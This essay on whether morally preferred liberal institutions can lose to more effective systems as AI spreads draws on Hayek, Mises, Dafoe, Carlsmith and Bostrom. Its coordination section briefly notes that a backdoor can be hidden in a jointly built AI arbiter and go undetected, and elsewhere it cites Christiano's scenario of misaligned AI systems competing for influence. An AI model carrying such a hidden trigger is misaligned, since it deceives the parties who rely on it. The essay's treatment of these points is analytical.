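# When the morally better social system is not the one that wins: liberal institutions, effectiveness and AI

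## What does it mean for the better system and the winning system to come apart?

Liberal institutions are competitive markets, private property, free speech, the rule of law and contested elections. People who favour them tend to argue both that they treat people fairly and leave them free, and that societies that have them grow richer, invent more and hold their own against rivals. As long as both the moral and the practical claims hold, nobody has to say which matters more. Artificial intelligence makes that question harder to avoid. A well-known argument for the practical strength of liberal institutions rests on how little any single decision-maker can know, and AI might change that. If it did, a society that most liberals think morally worse could become the stronger one.

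The *ethically preferred system* is the way of organising a society that someone judges morally best, regardless of how well it competes. *Effectiveness* is a society's ability to grow, innovate, defend itself, and either outlast its rivals or lead them to imitate it. *The match* means that the ethically preferred system is also the most effective one, while *divergence* means that a less preferred system is more effective than the preferred one.

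Whether the better system is also the winning one depends on both a moral ranking and a ranking by strength. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about growth and military power and still disagree about whether the two rankings diverge. When Soviet planning fell behind in the 1980s, someone who thought it the most just arrangement available would have seen a divergence, while a liberal would have seen a match.

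### Good and powerful

Whether a social system wins and whether it is good are different questions, but people easily take strength as a sign of merit because goodness and power often go together. Honest courts, for example, treat people fairly and also attract investors. The English philosopher G. E. Moore, whose argument is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), held that no purely factual description of a thing settles whether it is good, because it always makes sense to go on and ask. Someone who knows that an empire conquered all its neighbours can still sensibly ask whether it was good, whereas someone who knows that an animal is a vixen has no reason to ask whether it is female. Philosophers still dispute how much Moore's argument proves about the nature of goodness, but the distinction between winning and being good requires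 only its modest claim that the two questions can have different answers.

Moore also suggested imagining a thing existing entirely on its own and asking whether it would still be good. If a liberal society had the planet to itself, much of what we mean by effectiveness would no longer apply, because there would be no rivals to outdo. But it would matter just as much as before whether people there could speak freely or get a fair trial.

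The thought experiment leads to a distinction between two ways of valuing the same institution. Something has *intrinsic value* if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is good because of what it brings about. Free speech can have both. A defender may give an instrumental argument, that critics can expose a cracked dam or a false harvest figure early enough that fewer people drown or starve. She may also think that a government wrongs a person by silencing him even if he had nothing useful to say, in which case she values free speech for its own sake.

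The philosopher William Frankena's list of some thirty intrinsic goods includes freedom, self-expression and power. A person can count power as one good among many without concluding that the more powerful of two societies is the better one.

Technology affects these two values differently. If software found cracked dams and false harvest figures faster than any journalist, free speech would matter somewhat less for exposing errors, but silencing the man would still wrong him just as much.

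### The parts of the liberal bundle

Liberal institutions can exist separately from one another. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries on democracy with the help of some 4,200 experts, builds its main index from two components. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines the electoral component as covering free and fair elections, parties that can compete, and enough freedom of speech and of the media to make the contest reasonably level. The liberal component covers a legislature and courts that can check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Neither definition mentions competitive markets.

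Within one country, some components can decline while others stay stable. In the United States, V-Dem's score for the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the scores for the electoral components stayed stable. These scores summarise expert judgements, not direct measurements, but the pattern is at least coherent, because a country can keep holding real elections while the winner faces fewer limits between them.

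Countries can also keep holding elections after losing much of the rest of democracy. According to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without the freedom and fairness needed to make them a real test of the government. More people now live in electoral autocracies than under any other type of government. Madhyamam Online's *India remains electoral autocracy, falls to 105 on Liberal Democracy Index* reports V-Dem's count of 3.8 billion people, in countries that include India, Pakistan and Indonesia. Seven per cent of the world's population lives in liberal democracies.

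Markets can exist without elections. China has one of the lowest scores on V-Dem's index, yet it has a vast economy in which private companies compete for customers. Hong Kong under British rule had open markets, secure property and independent courts for decades, even though London appointed its governor.

"Liberal institutions are more effective" is several claims. The argument about what decision-makers can know mainly concerns markets and property, while the argument that open criticism catches mistakes concerns free speech. Investors' confidence that nobody will seize their factories depends on the rule of law, and the peaceful removal of a failing government depends on elections. AI could undermine one of these arguments without weakening the others. The most effective arrangement might also turn out to be a mixture, with competitive markets to produce wealth but no elections to restrain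 the rulers. For anyone who cares about self-government, the winning system would then not be the better one, even though it would have the competitive markets that the Soviet Union lacked.

### Three things called centralisation

*Centralised control* is an arrangement in which one body takes decisions that many people or organisations would otherwise take. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a chain of cafés as an example. Whoever chooses a café's menu, whether the local manager or head office, holds the *decision rights* over it, meaning the authority to decide how an asset or a person's work is used. The manager may know that the office block next door empties on Fridays, while other managers know different things about their own streets. Such facts are *dispersed knowledge*, which is relevant to decisions but spread over many people and never held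 by one mind. The manager may also sense which customers want conversation but be unable to write down how she does it. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words.

The body at the centre can be of very different kinds, and three of them come up constantly in arguments about AI:

- State planning is economic. A government body decides what farms and factories produce, and often at what prices.
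- Authoritarian rule is political. One leader or party governs without contested elections, and without courts or a legislature able to stop it.
- Corporate concentration is private. A few firms come to hold a large share of an economy's decisions or information.

Any of them can occur without the others. China's rulers allow a great deal of private enterprise. In the late 1940s, Britain's elected government rationed food and nationalised coal and the railways, and voters removed it in 1951. Managers at Walmart's headquarters, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, decide which items each shop will stock, and this does not take away any American's right to vote.

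Evidence about one kind is therefore weak evidence about another. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against state planning on the grounds that no central authority could gather the knowledge an economy runs on. Acemoglu (2023) asked whether AI overturns that critique. In the same column, which also ran in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, he raised a separate worry about corporate concentration, because Alphabet and Microsoft, which then led the technology, were themselves in the business of centralising information. A reader could reject AI-assisted planning as hopeless and still find this worry persuasive.

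Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw lessons for whole economies from a model that has a headquarters and local managers but no government. Its formal results concern who should own and control assets within an organisation. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their work, has "quibbles with the leap" from such a model to conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. He points out that, by the same reasoning, any sign that AI spreads decisions outward would mean a new age of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism. He leaves it to others to judge whether the leap is sound, but his caution seems right. A head office that runs its cafés well operates in a market, with prices it did not set and competitors that can take its customers, while a planning ministry for a whole country has neither.

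Showing that economic centralisation leads to authoritarian rule requires a further argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig sketch one in which large firms gain lobbying power and firms that run AI systems become gatekeepers of public debate. They add that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those who hold power are accountable. By contrast, claims that automated censorship or surveillance keeps rulers in office are directly about authoritarian rule, and could be true even if central planning became no more effective.

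### Two societies, scored

An invented example shows how the morally better system can stop being the one that wins. Aster is a society with all five liberal institutions. In Bracken, a single party governs, a ministry directs the economy, and nobody may publish criticism of either. An observer with liberal values gives each society one score out of ten for moral quality and another for effectiveness. Then a new technology lets Bracken's ministry forecast demand and assign work far better than before, but the ministry does this by reading every citizen's messages and overriding their choice of job.

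| | Moral quality, before and after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Bracken | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Before the technology, Aster is both the ethically preferred system and the most effective one, so the two rankings match. Afterwards they diverge, because Aster is still ethically preferred but Bracken is the most effective. The only number in the table that has changed is Bracken's effectiveness. Aster's judges are as independent and its newspapers as free as before, and its citizens can still vote the government out, so if these were good reasons to prefer Aster, they still are.

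The example rests on two assumptions. It holds Bracken's moral score fixed, although a richer Bracken might feed and house its people better. An observer who cares about welfare could raise the score from 3 to 5 on those grounds, and the divergence would remain. Only if the score passed 8 would it disappear, because Bracken would then have become the preferred system. (Whether winning should itself count towards the moral score is another matter.)

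Another assumption behind the table is that Aster gains nothing from the technology, because the gain comes from reading private messages and assigning people to jobs, which Aster's values forbid. Some writers on the long-term future would question this on the basis of the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Aster's firms could copy Bracken's technology and catch up if only the forecasting were useful. As it is, Aster could match Bracken's 9 only by giving up part of its 8. Competition may push it to do so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind described military and economic competition as forcing societies through the doors that technology opens.

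The two columns are seldom so separate in real data. V-Dem publishes a version of its index that gives larger economies more weight, and this has fallen by over 36 per cent from its peak in 2000. The weighted index falls both when autocracies produce a growing share of the world's output and when rich democracies become less democratic, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that autocracies are winning. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, a rich democracy that became less democratic. That is a change in the moral column, not evidence about which system is more effective.

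The size of a gap matters as much as its direction. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2 per cent a year while the other grows at 2.2 per cent, the faster one is about 10 per cent larger after fifty years. The slower society has given up some income for its institutions, but the loss is small enough that it can keep them. If the rival grows at 6 per cent instead, it ends up almost seven times as large, and it may be able to outspend the slower society on everything from research to weapons.

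A gap in effectiveness is small when the preferred society can tolerate the disadvantage and keep its system. It is decisive when the rival can conquer or coerce that society, or leave it no workable option except imitation. No single ratio marks the boundary, because mountains, allies or a nuclear deterrent can keep a much poorer country safe, while a modest lead in one military technology could decide a war between equally wealthy countries. Since effectiveness has several components, a society might also fall well behind in growth but keep up in defence. Its citizens would then be poorer than their neighbours but could still choose whether to accept that.

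## Why would a divergence be dangerous?

A divergence would be dangerous because citizens who think their institutions are worth a lower income may not be able to keep them for long. If stronger societies conquer weaker ones, or weaker ones copy the strong to avoid conquest, the ethically preferred system can disappear even though nobody decided it was worse.

### How an option becomes a necessity

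Before he joined Google DeepMind, Allan Dafoe was an academic who studied *technological determinism*, a family of views on which technology shapes societies more than their members' choices do. His remark that competition forces societies through the doors that technology opens, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours in 2025, was a reply to critics who said that people are free to stay where they are. The argument behind it has four steps:

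1. A new technology makes a new way of organising life possible, and every group is free to ignore it.
2. One group adopts it in a form that gives it an economic or military advantage.
3. That group uses its advantage to take resources, markets or territory from groups that held back, or threatens to.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or they shrink.

A morally worse but more effective social system could win without anyone wanting that outcome, even if every group but one would have preferred that nobody adopt it. This is why Dafoe denies that history is just the sum of what people try to achieve. He mentions the agricultural revolution, which probably left the typical person less healthy for a very long time. Farming spread anyway, presumably because farmers could feed more people, and so more soldiers, from the same land.

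Dafoe describes selection as working at several levels. The villagers and their culture determine whether a village tries a new way of living. Whether that way of living spreads depends on resources, for which the village competes with its neighbours, and for most of history it also depended on surviving wars with them. He puts the natural environment above these levels, and it can ruin a society that has beaten all its rivals. A way of life can therefore be popular at home and still fail at a higher level.

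His main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years from the early 1600s, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology. This is too strong, since some workshops kept making old-fashioned matchlocks, but the country did fall behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and announced that he would come back to settle terms for trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government was sending people abroad to learn Western industry.

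Dafoe likes the Japanese case because the pressure came from foreign ships that everyone could see, whereas in most countries fear of rivals is mixed with admiration for them. But the case also shows how long a society can hold out. The sea protected Japan for two centuries, and Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would never have had that freedom. We can establish from one case, chosen for its clarity, that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates.

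Military advantages also tend to build up slowly. *Engines of power* (2023), which Dafoe wrote with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, traces how armed forces adopted electricity for communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. This took many decades, and militaries gained more when their civilian economies had stronger electrical skills and industry. If AI follows the same course, a society that is falling behind should have time to notice. But the problem would be harder to fix, because a few well-funded weapons programmes could not make up for a weak civilian industry.

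### Conquest, imitation and exit

Conquest is the most direct way for a more effective system to replace a better one, but Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. Wiblin suggested that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, surely doesn't design its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe replied that competitive pressure still affects domestic politics, because politicians have a powerful argument for reform when they can claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary.

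So competition can change a society that nobody attacks, because its leaders look ahead. Dafoe borrows the idea of *vicarious selection* from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones before anyone dies in a crash. A government can likewise compare itself with its rivals and reform before it loses a war. Communities also tend to admire others that are rich or powerful, and this leads them to imitate those others. Imitation is error-prone, though, because outsiders often cannot tell which of a rival's practices made it strong. A government might copy Bracken's censorship when Bracken owed its success to its forecasting.

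A society may also copy only part of a rival's system. Dafoe recounts a case from the energy historian Thomas Hughes, in which Britain long kept a patchwork of local power plants. Hughes thought this suited the country's democratic ethos because localities controlled their own supply. The extra costs eventually became excessive during a period of war, and Britain adopted a national grid. It gave up local control of electricity, but its elections and courts survived. Competition may therefore remove some liberal institutions and leave others in place, and the ones it removes may not be those people valued most.

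People and capital can also leave. If Bracken grows faster, investors can earn more there, and a firm can move its money in a day. Workers move more slowly, and the freedoms that make Aster ethically preferable also give them a reason to live there. East Germany lost some three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but West Germany was richer as well as freer. Migration would help a poorer Aster only if enough engineers would accept lower pay in order to read and say what they like. Investors care less about these freedoms, although those who fear that a government will seize their factories have reason to keep them where the courts are independent.

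### The objection that people choose

Dafoe was arguing against scholars known as *social constructivists*. They studied closely how people developed bicycles, aircraft and other inventions, and found rival visions, dead ends and designs that could easily have turned out differently. They found that people, not "technology", made the decisions. On their view, a minister who says that competition leaves no alternative is making a choice and denying responsibility for it.

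This is a political objection as well as a historical one. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If everyone in Aster is convinced that the country will eventually have to copy Bracken's ministry, few will organise against it, and afterwards the change will seem to have been inevitable.

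Dafoe thinks the two camps are looking at different scales. Researchers who work close up tend to find people making decisions, while those who compare whole civilisations tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He imagines a science of waves in which some researchers study wind and others study stones thrown into water. A colleague reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead but cannot explain why. The others would be wrong to dismiss him, because the pattern is real. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism behind the large patterns of history. Wars are common over several centuries but rare in the few years that a close-up study usually covers, so the constructivists' methods were likely to miss their influence.

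The point about scale does reconcile much of the evidence, but it leaves a difficulty.

 

Dafoe claims that the pressure arrives "eventually". If that can mean two hundred years, hardly any successful refusal could count as evidence against his claim. Someone deciding whether to give up contested elections needs to know whether the pressure will arrive in ten years or two hundred, which depends on how large the disadvantage is and how fast it grows.

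### How far behind can a society afford to fall?

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the preferred society grows at 2 per cent a year while its rival grows at 3 per cent. After *t* years the rival is larger by a factor of (1.03 / 1.02)^*t*. The table also shows the share of output that the slower society would need to spend on its armed forces to match a rival that spends 5 per cent of its own, if money buys the same strength on both sides.

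| Years | Slower economy (start = 1) | Faster economy (start = 1) | Relative lead | Share needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 4.38 | 1.63 | 8.1% |
| 100 | 7.24 | 19.22 | 2.65 | 13.3% |

The lead doubles about every 71 years. After a century the slower society would have to spend 13 per cent of its output on defence, a heavy burden for a country at peace, but the rest of its output would still be more than six times its entire output at the start. A rich society could bear this if its citizens cared enough about their institutions. If the rival grew at 6 per cent, as in the earlier example, defence would take about 34 per cent of the slower society's output after only fifty years, a share few societies have sustained outside a major war.

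The slower society may not need to spend as much as its rival. Dafoe describes the *offence-defence balance* as the cost to an attacker of doing damage, compared with the cost to a defender of preventing or repairing it. If each pound spent on defence offset three spent on attack, the society in the table could protect itself after a century by spending about 4.4 per cent of its output. The balance can also favour the attacker, as in Dafoe's example of a biological weapon, which can do great harm before anyone has distributed a vaccine. Allies could also help the slower society. After fifty years, an ally 63 per cent of its size would close the gap.

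The danger also depends heavily on whether liberal institutions lower output or slow its growth. Suppose that Aster gives up 10 per cent of its income to keep its messages private and let people choose their own jobs, but grows as fast as Bracken. A century later it is still only 10 per cent behind. Slower growth is far more threatening because the loss compounds, but it is a strong assumption that a gap in growth rates would stay constant for a century, since slower economies can usually copy techniques that faster ones have already developed.

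### When copying is not enough

In a public talk in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition, and distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. The first is *negative-sum competition*, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Suppose that Aster and Bracken each spend 10 per cent of their output on weapons, and that each would be just as safe if both spent 2 per cent. An agreement to cut spending to that level would free 8 per cent of each one's output for other uses. They may fail to reach an agreement because each fears that the other will cheat, but both have a reason to look for inspections or guarantees that would make it work.

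Carlsmith thinks that failures of the strategy-stealing assumption are harder to deal with. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as though she were the second player. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

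The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to influence over the future. He imagined that AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1 per cent of the world's resources and that humans control the other 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could then expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, there are a hundred equally capable parties with equal resources, so by symmetry each should get an equal share.

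The same reasoning would hold between societies only if each were equally good at gaining influence. Liberal countries with 60 per cent of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 60 per cent of its influence. They would do whatever their rivals did to gain power, and their better values would show in how they used it. Aster doesn't meet this condition, because its values forbid it to copy Bracken's ministry.

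Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- People who refuse to lie or steal may lose to people who do both.
- Those who care about fragile human beings have to spend resources protecting them.
- An agent that never stops to reflect may outrun a more careful one, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards.

His most extreme case is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would regret the waste and welcome an agreement to stop. The locust-like agent would have no reason to agree, because it wants to burn through resources.

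Unlike locusts, real governments may be open to a bargain. Bracken's rulers presumably want security, wealth and admiration, and Aster may be able to offer them some of these in exchange for restraint. But they would lose something by giving up the ministry, whereas both sides gain when an arms race ends. If surveillance also keeps them in office, Aster may be unable to offer enough to persuade them.

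Carlsmith concedes that the worry is easier to state when he can pick any opponent he likes. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had an advantage over ours, but a rival with such values may never appear. He also doesn't think competitiveness can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses on land. Still, he does not accept that the success of liberal arrangements over the past century settles the matter, because the political systems tried in that time are a small sample of those possible.

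The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the general worry earlier, in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, which questioned the belief that evolution tends to produce more of what we value. In one scenario, minds run on computers and buy standard mental functions from outside, until the most productive arrangements contain nobody who is conscious. In another, consciousness survives, but play, art and leisure die out because they no longer help anyone compete. Both scenarios are speculative, but they share the argument about societies' reasoning that what people value has so far survived alongside what wins, and that a change in conditions could separate the two.

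### Losing support at home

A divergence can also bring down liberal institutions without pressure from abroad. Suppose that of every hundred voters in Aster, 40 would keep contested elections even if that left them considerably worse off, 35 support elections because free countries are rich, and 25 would prefer a strong leader. At first, 75 support elections. Then Bracken pulls ahead, and the 35 conclude that elections no longer bring prosperity. Support falls to 40, although no voter's values have changed.

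The 35 are not being unreasonable, because they valued elections as a means and have learned that another means works better. For years nobody could distinguish them from the committed 40, because both groups said they supported democracy. Only a divergence reveals how many people would support a free institution even if they had to give something up to keep it.

This process can begin before any real divergence exists, because voters respond to what they believe. A few years of fast growth in Bracken, or convincing false statistics, might persuade the 35. People who defend liberal institutions only by pointing to prosperity make the problem worse, because they teach others to judge elections by a standard that elections may one day fail. Separately, governments might lose interest in popular consent if machines could do the work that governments now need people to do.

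### How bleak would unconstrained competition be?

How far to go in preventing all this depends partly on how bad the competitive world would be. Carlsmith is less certain about this than his label "locusts" suggests, and he came to regret the label as unfair to the beings it describes. Even an agent that cared only about expansion would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so it would need to be highly intelligent and keep learning. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself is conscious. If so, a world of such agents would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, with strategies constantly changing, as in an ecosystem.

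Carlsmith is more doubtful about other goods. Competition rewards cooperation between parties that are useful to each other, but this gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. He also doubts that whatever works well will be beautiful, since missiles work well and are not especially beautiful. More generally, he argues that when everyone optimises for one of two different things, getting more of it tends to stop bringing the other, even if the two used to go together. He concludes that a world of unlimited competition might be tolerable, but is likely enough to be terrible that we should not simply let it happen.

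An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that markets are a case of competition rewarding goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people with money want. So a competitive world economy could serve its customers very well even if most of the spending power belonged to rulers who had no interest in their subjects' freedom.

### What could be done about it?

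Coordination is the obvious remedy when every side is losing. Dafoe regards global coordination as almost essential to a good outcome from AI, and thinks AI might make it easier. Bargainers often hide what they would accept, because revealing it would weaken their position. Dafoe suggests that each side could give its private information to an AI delegate, and the two delegates could negotiate inside a sealed system that would release only a proposed deal or a report that there was none.

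Both sides also have to keep any deal they make. Dafoe describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for the AI systems of rival powers to jointly build another AI system. Each side would check it for secret bias, and then both would give it the power to decide. Dafoe warns against counting on this. People can hide a *backdoor* in a model, a trigger that makes it behave completely differently, and other parties may be unable to find it. Even if the checks worked, both societies would have handed their decisions to a single body, which is centralised control on a larger scale.

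Better bargaining also helps only those who take part in it. Dafoe notes that cooperation can harm those left out, as when criminals learn to work together. The rulers of two authoritarian states might use better bargaining tools to end an arms race, which would reduce the danger of war, and then use the same tools to agree to return each other's dissidents.

Where agreement fails, the remaining option is to limit competition by force. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, at least against locust-like values, and he openly admits that it is frightening. Someone would have to identify dangerous competitors early and stop them from growing. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The result might be totalitarian, or merely stagnant, with those in charge using their power to keep out newcomers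 as the old guilds did. In 2004 Bostrom proposed a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which he said could take many forms, including a democratic one. But a body strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor would be hard to remove, and being able to remove a bad government is one of the main reasons for wanting contested elections.

Liberal democracies already impose milder limits, such as forbidding child labour and breaking up monopolies. Another member of Carlsmith's audience said his conclusion sounded much like what these countries already do under capitalism, and Carlsmith more or less agreed. But no court can enforce rules on Bracken the way a national government can enforce them on every firm in the country. Allied countries can refuse to sell Bracken equipment it needs, which may slow it down but won't make its rulers give up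 their ministry.

Aster could instead try to become more effective without giving up its institutions. Dafoe's example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that summarises what a group of people think about a political issue and drafts a statement of common ground that they can accept. Dafoe says its statements were better than those written by people the researchers had hired for the same task. He works for the company that built it, and good statements would not by themselves make a country well governed. Even so, faster and better public deliberation would strengthen Aster in a way consistent with its values.

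AI that helps citizens deliberate would narrow the gap only if Aster gained more from AI than Bracken did. Bracken's ruling party forbids criticism, but it might still use a similar system to find out what people want. The party could then avoid some of the mistakes that voters punish in a democracy, without ever letting people vote.

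## Why would dispersed knowledge favour liberal institutions?

Before its new technology arrived, Bracken scored only 5 for effectiveness. The best-known explanation of why such a society would lag comes from the *socialist calculation debate*, which took place mostly between the two world wars. Economists disagreed about whether a state that owned all the factories could work out how to use them.

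### Prices for things nobody sells

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) accepted that planners could learn how much people valued consumer goods. They could hand out coupons for the goods, let people trade, and see, for example, whether smokers swapped one cigar for five cigarettes. But planners would have no prices for *capital goods*, the machines, materials and buildings that people use to make other things, because the state would own all of these and nobody would buy or sell them.

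Mises used the example of a railway. Suppose one route needs 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while a longer route around a hill needs 14,000 tonnes but only 1.5 million hours. At £500 a tonne and £10 an hour, the longer route is cheaper, because it uses £2 million more steel but saves £5 million of labour. If steel costs £1,500 a tonne, the shorter route is cheaper. Without prices, the planners cannot tell whether the labour saved is worth the extra steel.

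Some socialists proposed to count everything in hours of labour. Mises imagined two products that each take ten hours to make, including the time spent producing their raw material, but one uses twice as much of that material as the other. Measured in labour, the two would be equally costly even if the material was running out.

Mises conceded that a socialist economy in which nothing changed could keep following the pattern it had inherited from the market. He still concluded that socialism would abolish rational economic life, which was more than he had shown. The Soviet Union did build many railways, and a more defensible version of his claim is that planners will choose the wrong route more often and won't find out afterwards.

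### The market socialists' answer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that planners could have prices without having markets. Before Mises wrote, the Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown that one set of equations described both an efficient socialist economy and a competitive one. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, offered a way to solve the equations by trial and error. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, set out the procedure:

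1. A planning board announces a price for every capital good.
2. Each manager chooses the mix of inputs that costs least at those prices, and sets output where the cost of one more unit equals its price.
3. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.
4. Managers adjust, and the board repeats the process until supply and demand match.

Abba Lerner and several others proposed variants. Lerner stressed that prices are useful because they lead people who pursue their own interest to serve the general interest, as Adam Smith also thought. Lange suggested that a grateful socialist state should put up a statue of his opponent Mises in the great hall of its planning board.

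Many economists after the Second World War believed that Lange had won. Cottrell and Cockshott contrast this view with a later account, which the economist Don Lavoie argued most fully. In Lavoie's view, the two sides had addressed different problems. Lange had shown how to reach an equilibrium in which every market clears, while the Austrians were worried about an economy that never settles into equilibrium because tastes and techniques keep changing.

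Friedrich Hayek, who sided with Mises, made a similar point against Lange. In *Socialist Calculation*, Hayek (1940) said that two older proposals were no longer viable: running an economy on physical units such as energy, and having officials calculate all the prices themselves. The remaining proposal was for a board to set prices by trial and error, and he objected that it would change them too slowly. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, add another difficulty. If factories have asked for 100 engines and only 80 exist, somebody has to decide who goes without while the board searches for the right price. Lange's rules don't settle this, whereas a market gives the engines to whoever will pay most.

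### Facts that never reach one mind

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge needed to make the best use of resources is dispersed among many people, and that the pieces they hold are incomplete and often contradict one another. If somebody knew every person's preferences and every available resource, he wrote, finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic.

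Hayek was thinking of everyday facts, such as which days a machine stands idle, or where there is surplus stock that could fill a gap when a delivery fails. A shipper uses such knowledge to earn his living by filling empty space on tramp steamers. Hayek thought that people look down on it because it isn't scientific, although it can be just as useful as knowledge of a better technique.

A planning board would receive statistics, and statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences between the things they count. A total of 500 idle lorries, for example, doesn't show which ones are on the wrong side of the country. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot", who knows these details and can act before they change.

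Hayek wrote that which system uses knowledge better depends on whether it is easier to give one authority everything that scattered individuals know, or to give those individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. In 1945 he could assume that the first was much harder. But new technology can change how hard it is to communicate knowledge.

### What the price of tin conveys

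The man on the spot has a problem too, because he knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system. In his example, either someone somewhere in the world has found a new use for tin or a source of it has failed. Most users of tin don't know which, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know.

Suppose the price of tin rises from £20 to £26 a kilo. A cannery can replace each kilo of tin with another coating for £23, so it switches. An organ builder has no good substitute for the tin in his pipes, so he pays the £26. A scrap dealer who can recover tin for £24 a kilo, which was unprofitable at the old price, starts doing so. As canneries buy more of the other coating, its price rises too, and its other users begin to use less. The people who can save tin most cheaply do so, even though no official knows who they are.

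Hayek called this a "marvel" and said that people would have hailed it as one of the great triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it. He claimed only that people move in the right direction with very little information, not that it works perfectly.

The price doesn't show why tin is scarce, and this matters more than Hayek allowed. A cannery buying tin for next week needs only the price, but one deciding whether to spend millions on a production line for the other coating also wants to know whether a mine has flooded for two months or run out for good. The prices of contracts for future delivery give part of the answer, because they reflect what traders expect. Firms also pay for news about mines, which they would be unlikely to do if the price were enough.

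Prices also leave out whatever nobody buys or sells. Mises wrote in 1920 that an engineer estimating the cost of a waterworks can count the tourists it will drive away, but not the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil. He thought people could weigh such things directly. The wants of people who lack the money to pay are harder to deal with. Cottrell and Cockshott object that luxury cars may earn more than simple housing, but this does not show that they are the better use of steel.

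### Four claims about knowledge

"The knowledge problem" contains at least four claims, though defenders of markets often treat it as one. More computing power would affect these claims differently.

| Claim | Example | What more computing power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is dispersed | A docker knows that tonight's ship will leave half empty | Match the ship to a cargo, but only after somebody reports the space |
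| Some knowledge is tacit | A baker can feel when dough is ready but can't explain how | Nothing by itself, without records of what the baker does |
| Some knowledge comes into existence only when people act and compete | Nobody knows whether a new drink will sell until somebody sells it | Improve the guess, but not replace the trial |
| One mind can't process it all | Millions of prices and quantities affect one another | A great deal |

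Computing power bears most directly on the argument that a single mind is too limited to plan an economy. Mises had written that one man's mind, however cunning, was too weak to value an economy's countless capital goods. In the 1930s, Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could solve the thousands of equations that planning would require. Lange replied in 1967, "so what's the trouble?" He wrote that a computer would solve them in less than a second, and he called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age". He was reviving a proposal that Hayek had declared dead in 1940. But Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

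Yuri Maltsev, an economist who had worked in Soviet Moscow, recalled a colleague joking that computers could produce a complete and consistent plan for the following year in 30,000 years. The number was not a serious estimate, but if computers doubled in speed every two years, the same job would take less than a year after three decades. Lavoie criticised Hayek for mentioning the equations a planner would have to solve at all, because this made it look as though faster computers could settle the debate over central planning.

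A computer cannot use dispersed facts that nobody has entered, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat transferring knowledge and processing it as separate problems in their formal model. Telephones, sensors and shared databases help with the transfer, but people also need a reason to report honestly. If a factory manager expects the board to base next year's target on this year's capacity, he will be tempted to understate that capacity, and a faster computer will not correct the false figure.

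Hayek's examples in 1945 are mostly facts that their holders could state. The shipper, for instance, could tell a ministry that his steamer was half-empty. Tacit knowledge, usually associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is harder to pass on because the people who have it can't put it into words. This difference matters for judging Hayek because people can type knowledge they can state into a phone and send it to a ministry.

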